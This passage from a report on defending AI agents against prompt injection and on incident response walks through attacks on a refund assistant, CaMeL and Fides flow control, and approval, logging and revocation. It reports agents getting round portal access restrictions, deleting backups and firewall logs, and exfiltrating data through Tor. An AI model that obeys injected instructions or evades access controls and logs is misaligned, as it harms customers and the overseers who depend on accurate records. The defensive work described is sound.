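| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |

A model can have a low rate for reasons other than resistance. Flash Lite completed only 28 per cent of harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and this may also have lowered its rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's rate of zero as general immunity, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

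Even a 1.5 per cent success rate is high for an address that accepts mail from anyone, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also rewrite the attempts that fail. In tests of attacks optimised this way, *Kairos* (2026) reports a success rate of 52.4 per cent with no defence and 8.8 per cent with its own system.

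Willison makes a similar objection to products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. At that rate, a filter would let through about 50 of every 1,000 hostile e-mails. It may be worth having as one layer, but the retailer also needs a control that works when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the data leaves the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a secrecy label, which lists who may read a piece of data, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it.

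When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is trusted only if both pieces are trusted. Suppose the customer and the refund clerks may read order 48213, but only the clerks and the fraud team may read a note about suspected fraud. Only the clerks may read a reply that draws on both, because only they may read both the order and the note.

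Before the agent uses a tool, two rules can apply. The secrecy rule requires every recipient to be a permitted reader:

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

The trust rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.

The secrecy rule stops the assistant from mailing order 48213 to the stranger, because he is not one of the order's readers. The rule works whether an attacker misled the model or the model chose the wrong address. It would also stop a reply to the customer that quoted the fraud note. But it would allow a fraudulent refund that disclosed nothing, so the retailer also needs the trust rule.

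Labels are difficult to apply to language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped an answer. The cautious approach is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the refund assistant reads a customer's e-mail, its whole context becomes untrusted and the trust rule blocks every refund. CaMeL and Fides avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

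### One refund through CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed CaMeL from an idea in Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which divides the work between two models. One plans and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after seeing "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years.

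CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from, so it cannot plan from a stranger's e-mail. The retailer could instead write a standing instruction to refund damaged items when the message comes from the buyer's address. CaMeL would then handle the claim about the cracked kettle as follows.

1. The planning model reads the standing instruction and the tool descriptions, but not the e-mail. It writes a short Python program containing all the steps.
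2. A special interpreter runs the program and fetches the e-mail. It records that the text came from an outsider.
3. The program gives the e-mail to the model without tools, which extracts the order number, 48213, and the claim that the item arrived damaged. The interpreter records that both came from the e-mail.
4. The program looks up the order. The interpreter records that only the buyer and the refund clerks may read the result.
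5. Before the refund, the interpreter checks the retailer's policy. This could accept an order number from an e-mail only if the sender's address matches the order, and require the amount to come from the order system.
6. Before the reply, the interpreter checks that the recipient may read everything in the message.

If the e-mail also contains a request for the last fifty orders, the planning model never receives that request, and its program has no step that would fetch them. The other model might follow the request, but it can only return a wrong value. If it returned a different customer's order number, the policy in step 5 would stop the refund.

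The attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. If a customer lies about the kettle, the program takes the branch for damaged goods and pays her £40.

Planning everything in advance also makes the agent less flexible. The planning model needs the format of each tool's results before any tool runs, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to every tool description in their tests. If a customer has forgotten her order number, the program can help her only if the planning model included steps for that case.

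### How Fides differs

Fides, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. Data that would not change the label of the planning model's context stays visible, so the model can use it to choose the next step.

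When the next step depends on the hidden text, Fides can send a question to a separate model and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", or to a fixed list. A yes or no cannot contain a hostile instruction, so the policy may allow the planning model to receive the answer and act on it. The refund assistant could check this way whether the e-mail reports damage, then either pay a refund or send delivery information.

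Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still have serious consequences. In their example, the agent asks whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, and a source's one-word answer, "yes", is enough to send the draft outside the organisation. The policy must therefore also specify who may answer. For example, a customer's e-mail should never decide whether the retailer has approved her refund.

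| | CaMeL | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| When it plans | Once, before reading any untrusted data | Again after each step |
| What the planning model can see | The request and the tool descriptions | Also trusted results, and hidden data that it asks to inspect |
| What stops a forbidden disclosure | A policy check before each tool call | A policy check before each tool call |

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

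Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. The benchmark still recorded a few, but the researchers examined these by hand and judged them harmless or wrongly scored.

The checks sharply reduced the number of tasks that agents completed, even when nobody was attacking them.

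| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, Fides's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks, but about 34 points lower than that of one without checks. Some of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids. Other failures came from the model's mistakes in handling variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised completion on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

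*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an independent run of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system that *SecureClaw* presents completed 59, though CaMeL's published code had to be adapted for the comparison. In the runs reported by *MetaPermit* (2026), much of CaMeL's protection came from tasks that the agent left unfinished. In 4,706 of 5,581 such cases, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. Those runs used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to produce the kind of program that CaMeL needs.

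Better models should therefore lose less task completion. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Open-ended work may remain harder. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several other defences on less predictable tasks. With the best of them, completion fell from about 80 per cent on AgentDojo to 53.4 per cent.

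A system that separates the two models still needs policy checks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without a policy, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With the policy on, every attack failed, but task completion fell sharply. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, and only 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, so the result depends heavily on which attacks a test includes.

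### What the guarantees assume

Both systems trust the user's request, so if the user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, the document's author effectively controls the agent. In two of the *LLMbda* tests without a policy, CaMeL's planning model responded to such a request by writing a program that could carry out any instruction in the document.

The labels also have to be right. For the Fides tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has no list of future attacks to work from. The retailer might mark the "delivery instructions" field as trusted because it comes from the order system, even though customers write it. The tests also left out Fides's restricted answers, so they don't measure how well that feature works.

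Fides tracks data that an agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant replies to ordinary customers within a minute but passes those under investigation to a clerk. A customer who waits an hour may guess that she is under investigation, although no message mentions it. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing every such inference would stop agents from using most external tools after reading anything secret. Their guarantee also does not cover clues such as the timing of messages and the size of network packets.

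The label marking data as untrusted can be lost when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise job applicants' details and send them to a colleague. A database entry contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent treated the entry as untrusted, but then included the summary in its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Like a confused deputy, it used its own authority on behalf of an attacker who had none, and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

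Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's result. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded against it. If the refund assistant asks the courier's agent about a parcel, it should pass the customer's words as data that the courier agent's planning model cannot read.

### Do agents make access control obsolete?

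An agent may also work out a protected fact from data it is allowed to read. *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Token Security, gives the example of a retailer's AI sales assistant that has no access to personal information. A manager asks which customers are most likely to cancel their subscriptions, and the assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories into a list of specific people. Each step follows the rules, but the list reveals information they were supposed to protect.

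The problem is real, but the example does not show that access control is obsolete. The assistant could identify people only because the three sources contained something linking their records, so the retailer had not really withheld personal information. If the assistant had received only monthly totals, it could not have produced the list. TechRadar also proposes authorization that adapts to each request, which is a form of access control, so the article makes a better case against fixed permissions than against permissions in general.

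Flow control can limit who sees some inferences. If only the support team may read the tickets and only the marketing team may read the purchase histories, a list of customers likely to cancel that is derived from both is open only to people who belong to both teams. The list inherits the access labels of its sources, even though nobody had thought of "likely to cancel" as a protected fact.

It cannot stop someone who is allowed to read all the inputs from drawing inferences from them. A clerk who sees that a customer has bought nappies and newborn clothes can guess that she has a baby. An agent makes this more serious because it could make such guesses about all 200,000 customers in a few days. Separate answers can also reveal private data when combined. If the assistant says that four households in a street returned a heater, and then that three did when number 12 is left out, the reader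 can work out that number 12 returned one. A policy that treats such totals as public would allow both answers.

| Leak | Permission check on each call | Flow control | Withholding the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mails an order to a stranger | Allows it | Blocks it if the labels and policy are correct | Prevents it |
| A reply to the customer quotes a fraud note | Allows it | Blocks it if the labels and policy are correct | Prevents it |
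| A slow reply reveals that a customer is under investigation | Allows it | Fides allows it | Prevents it if the reply time no longer depends on the investigation |
| A clerk infers that a customer has a baby | Allows it | Allows it if she may read all the orders | Prevents it if she sees only the order in question |
| The model's vendor keeps the text it receives | Allows it | Blocks it only if the policy treats the vendor as a recipient | Prevents it |

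The last row is easy to miss because Costa and colleagues set up Fides to check data before making tool calls but not before sending it to the model. The retailer has to decide separately what the vendor may receive.

Withholding data from an agent protects it without relying on labels, policies or the model's behaviour, but also prevents legitimate uses. A refund assistant that cannot see home addresses cannot tell a customer where the courier left her kettle. A clerk could answer that question instead, or the order system could e-mail the address to the account on the order without passing it through the assistant.

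## Human approval, activity records and withdrawal of access

Several of the controls described so far leave the final decision to a person. Meta's rule of two requires a person to supervise any agent with all three risky properties, Progent requires someone to approve any expansion of an agent's permissions, and the retailer could have a clerk release each refund. These controls help only if the person can judge what they are approving. If the clerk makes a mistake, or is never asked, the retailer needs records to find the damage and a way to stop the assistant.

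### What makes an approval meaningful

A person's approval of an action is meaningful only if they can see what the action will actually do, the approval covers only that action, and the agent cannot give the approval itself.

If the model writes the description of an action, the clerk may not see the action's real effect. Suppose a hostile e-mail leads the refund assistant to propose paying £40 into a stranger's bank account. The assistant might describe this as "resolve the kettle complaint". An ordinary program should build the clerk's screen from the values in the tool call: £40, order 48213, and an account number that the customer has never used. Zhou and Zhang also recommend that the screen show what extra access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

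An approval also gives little protection if the assistant can change the amount afterwards. SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description. The approval should work only once and expire soon, because a message that someone approved in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon if the recipient's contact details have changed.

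To stop the agent from approving its own request, the retailer can ask for confirmation on a separate trusted device, such as the clerk's phone.

1. The assistant proposes a refund. The order system stores the details and holds the payment.
2. The order system sends the details to an app on the clerk's phone, which the assistant cannot access.
3. The phone displays the order, amount and account. The clerk gives her fingerprint, and the phone's security chip signs those details.
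4. The order system checks the signature, compares the signed details with the stored ones and pays the refund once.

If an attacker controls the clerk's laptop, her phone still displays the account that will receive the money. Kevin Surace, chief executive of TokenCore, told Global Security Mag that approval by e-mail, pop-up or another agent is unacceptable because a compromised agent could then authorise its own transaction. TokenCore has a commercial interest in fingerprint checks, but his objection to e-mail approval applies to the refund assistant, which reads and sends mail from the refunds address and so could answer an approval request that arrived there.

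According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov argues that a passkey or password alone cannot show whether a person or an agent approved something, and his company has released open-source software that checks for a live face. His objection is strongest when the agent runs on the same device that holds the person's credentials. Using a key inside the clerk's phone would be much harder for an agent on the retailer's server. A face or fingerprint check still doesn't show that the clerk checked whether the kettle was broken.

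### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem Ryan Galluzzo of NIST calls "consent exhaustion". Approval rates, such as the 93 per cent for Claude Code, are a poor measure of it.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who judges every request perfectly will approve 99.9 per cent of them, and someone who never reads them will approve 100 per cent. A company could test whether its approvals work by mixing harmless imitations of attacks into the real requests and counting how many of the imitations its staff refuse.

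Agents can ask to run so many commands that having a person approve each one seems impractical. BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security software, found that coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored, as summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*.

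The assistant proposes a look-up, a refund and a reply for each of the retailer's 40 daily refund requests. The table again assumes that four of these requests exceed £50 and that each check takes the clerk three minutes.

| What the clerk approves | Decisions a day | Time needed | A false claim for £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 120 | 6 hours | She can refuse it |
| Each refund together with its look-up and reply | 40 | 2 hours | She can refuse it |
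| Only refunds above £50 | 4 | 12 minutes | The assistant pays it without her |

Grouping related calls saves four hours without giving up any decision that matters, because the three calls carry out a single choice. Zhou and Zhang recommend this kind of grouping, and suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions still hold. Each group has to be as specific as "Refund £40 on order 48213 and tell the customer", because an approval to "deal with today's refunds" would let a hostile e-mail add a payment that the clerk never considered.

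Requiring human approval only for large or irreversible actions saves time, but an attacker can keep each refund claim below the threshold. The order system can catch some of these claims by also requiring approval for unusual patterns, such as a third refund to the same account in a month. Ordinary code, not the model, should decide which actions need approval.

### Making mistakes reversible

If the retailer can easily undo an action, it has less need for human approval beforehand. Backups are the usual way to undo damage to data, but they only help if the agent cannot delete them too. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS deleted both the data and its backups.

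Restoring a backup can cause new problems. Suppose the retailer copies its order database at two in the morning and the assistant corrupts it at four in the afternoon. Restoring the copy loses 14 hours of changes. It also resets every order refunded during those hours to "paid", so the assistant could refund the same customers again. Before restarting the assistant, the retailer has to compare the restored orders with its payment provider's records.

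A delay can prevent some of these problems by giving staff time to cancel an action before it becomes final. The retailer could hold refunds to new bank accounts for 24 hours and hide deleted orders for 30 days before erasing them. Holding refunds only helps if someone reviews them or an alert flags the suspicious ones. It also makes honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

The retailer can ask a customer to return an overpayment, but it can't take back an address it has disclosed to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang point out that the compensating actions programmers use to reverse a failed transaction cannot undo a disclosure. Messages that contain personal data should therefore require human approval even when no money is involved.

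### What a useful record contains

A record should let someone who was not there establish who was responsible, what the agent did and why the system allowed it. For a £75 refund on a damaged toaster, the order system might store the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Clerk 17, who approved the refund on her phone at 10:41 |
| Agent | Refund assistant, copy 3 |
| Permission | One refund of up to £75 on order 50177, under version 12 of the refund policy |
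| Action | Refund £75 to the card used for the purchase |
| Result | Paid at 10:42, with the payment provider's reference number |

The result field should also include requests that the order system refused. If an assistant that normally opens one order per ticket has 30 look-ups refused, those refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* recommends recording what the agent read before it acted, where the material came from and when the agent retrieved it. With this record, the retailer can trace a bad refund to a particular e-mail and search for other tickets from the same sender. Rerunning the assistant is a poor substitute because AI incidents are hard to reproduce. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security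 Gaps*.

It matters who writes the activity record, because an agent's own log may leave out much of what happened on the machine. It contains what the model proposed and what its surrounding program reported back. *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a claim by Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, that about seven processes run on the operating system for every action in an agent's log. The extra processes aren't necessarily hidden activity, since one harmless command often starts several helper programs, but an investigator who has only the agent's log cannot tell which of those programs were harmless.

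An agent that can edit its log can destroy evidence of what it did, perhaps without intending to deceive. The agencies' patching agent deleted the firewall logs because someone asked it to tidy them up. The order system should therefore write its own record of each refund and send it to storage the assistant has no credentials to access. A thief who uses a stolen token and bypasses the assistant will still leave entries there.

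The retailer can make later changes detectable by chaining the entries together:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The hash function H computes a fingerprint for each entry in the activity record, and each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one change. The retailer keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, so an intruder cannot hide a change simply by recalculating the chain. This method reveals tampering, but it cannot reveal events that the order system never recorded, because they leave no gap in the chain.

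Detailed records also create a second store of private data. In the National Law Review, the law firm Epstein Becker Green advises companies to work out before an incident how to keep evidence and still meet their privacy obligations. The retailer could record order numbers but not home addresses, which an investigator can look up if necessary.

### How long incidents go unnoticed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to 18 June. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later.

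Better monitoring would help a company discover such an incident sooner, but delays after discovery need a different remedy, because the company then has to work out what its agent did, find the right person to tell and decide to tell them. The two dates don't show how much of the 84 days passed before discovery, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI was slow to notice or slow to report.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. For at least four days, Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. The UK AI Security Institute responded much faster when one of its test agents misbehaved. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

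These incidents are too few and too different to establish a typical delay. The institute was watching a test system, which is easier than noticing one unexpected visit among an agent's ordinary web requests. The dates also come from an opinion article in a trade magazine. Still, the incidents illustrate how strongly the damage depends on time.

| Limit in the retailer's order system | Most that an intruder could do in one day | In 84 days |
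|---|---|---|
| 200 look-ups an hour | 4,800 records | All 200,000 records, with time to spare |
| £2,000 in refunds a day | £2,000 | £168,000 |

A limit that contains an incident for a day may therefore do little to contain one that lasts all summer. The retailer could detect an attack sooner with a canary, a decoy that has no legitimate use. For example, it might add an invented customer with an unusual surname to the database and send an alert whenever anyone opens her record. An attacker working through all the customer records would eventually open hers, but one looking for a single order would not.

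### What withdrawal can and cannot stop

Once the retailer finds a problem, it will want to cancel the assistant's access. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of cancelling depends on how far each operation has progressed.

| Stage | What cancelling access does | What else the retailer must do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet opened an order | Blocks the look-up once the order system learns of the cancellation or the token expires | Cancel every other credential that would allow the look-up |
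| The assistant has already read the order | Leaves the copy in its context or memory | Delete the copy or block its use |
| A reply is waiting in the retailer's own queue | Stops it only if the queue checks again before sending | Add that check, or empty the queue |
| The payment provider has received a refund request | Does not cancel the request | Ask the provider to stop it |
| A refund request has timed out | Blocks another attempt | Find out whether the first attempt succeeded |
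| A customer's data has reached a stranger | Nothing | Warn the customer and limit further harm |

Timeouts can mislead the staff who take over from an agent, as well as the agent itself. If the assistant loses its access just after a £40 refund request times out, a clerk might assume that the refund failed and pay it again by hand. The order system should therefore show the outcome as unknown until the payment provider confirms it. A provider that rejects duplicate requests may still not report whether the first one went through.

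The retailer can cancel only the credentials it controls. If an agent stores a key for an outside service, only the company that issued the key can cancel it, usually at the account holder's request. The BeyondTrust article gives the example of OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of between several hundred dollars and $1,700 in one night. The retailer therefore needs to list in advance every credential each agent can use and where to cancel it.

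Cancelling credentials one at a time may be too slow. Sysdig describes a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds. An agent that loses one token could look for another. Disconnecting its machine may not be enough either, because agents can act through several connected services, according to the NIST workshop. A single switch could suspend the assistant's identity at the authorization server, the order system and the mail service, so that staff would not have to cancel each credential before the agent found another.

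Withdrawing access should not do more damage than necessary. The parcel-tracking agent might work for both the refund assistant and the delivery desk. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats each delegation as a separate link and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. The retailer could cut the link from the refund assistant without stopping deliveries. If the retailer suspects the tracking agent itself, it has to cut every link to that agent.

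Before deleting the affected machine, staff should save its logs and a copy of its disk. Deleting a single-use machine after each task can erase this evidence, so the retailer needs a way to keep a machine when an alert goes off.

### Ten practices from three US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents involving AI agents. The table combines that list with details from the National Law Review's summary.

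| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Limit permissions and network access; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and secure the monitors | Place canaries; keep agents away from logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity | Keep rejected tool calls; revoke credentials |
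| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Send affected organisations timelines and transcripts |

The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA singles out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but they are not intended for a retailer with a refund assistant, which, for example, has no model weights to preserve.

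Several of the agencies' recommendations would still suit the retailer. The agencies want operators to set rules for shutting agents down when an agent misbehaves or a monitor fails. They warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it, and they recommend checking important findings with people and with models from a different family. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems. The retailer might set up a staffed address for strangers who receive someone else's order details, provided the refund assistant does not handle the mail.

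The practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent breaches the operator's rules or safeguards through significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. Under this definition, an assistant that paid doubtful claims against policy to meet a deadline might have caused a control incident, while one that obeyed a hostile e-mail would not have. BeyondTrust objects that investigators often cannot tell the two apart at first. The retailer would do best to suspend the assistant in either case and classify the event later.

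In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the agencies' list of layers that operators should monitor for omitting identity records, which show which credential someone used, when and at which service. The list covers the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells tools for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud systems, and is its chief operating officer, so he has a commercial interest in such records.

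His criticism is partly right. When an agent logs in to another organisation's service with a genuine credential, the victim may see only an ordinary login, and an identity record may be the only way to connect that login with the agent. Operators also need to know which credentials an agent used before they can revoke them. But the document does cover identity elsewhere. It includes credential management among its preparations and calls for operators to revoke credentials after an incident, and ExecutiveGov reports that it refers readers to the guidelines on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's article even calls identity the strongest part of the document, although BeyondTrust has a similar commercial interest. The gap is therefore limited to one list, and the retailer can fill it by also monitoring the authorization server's records.

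NIST's report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas that need more attention. NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and may update its guidance on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.
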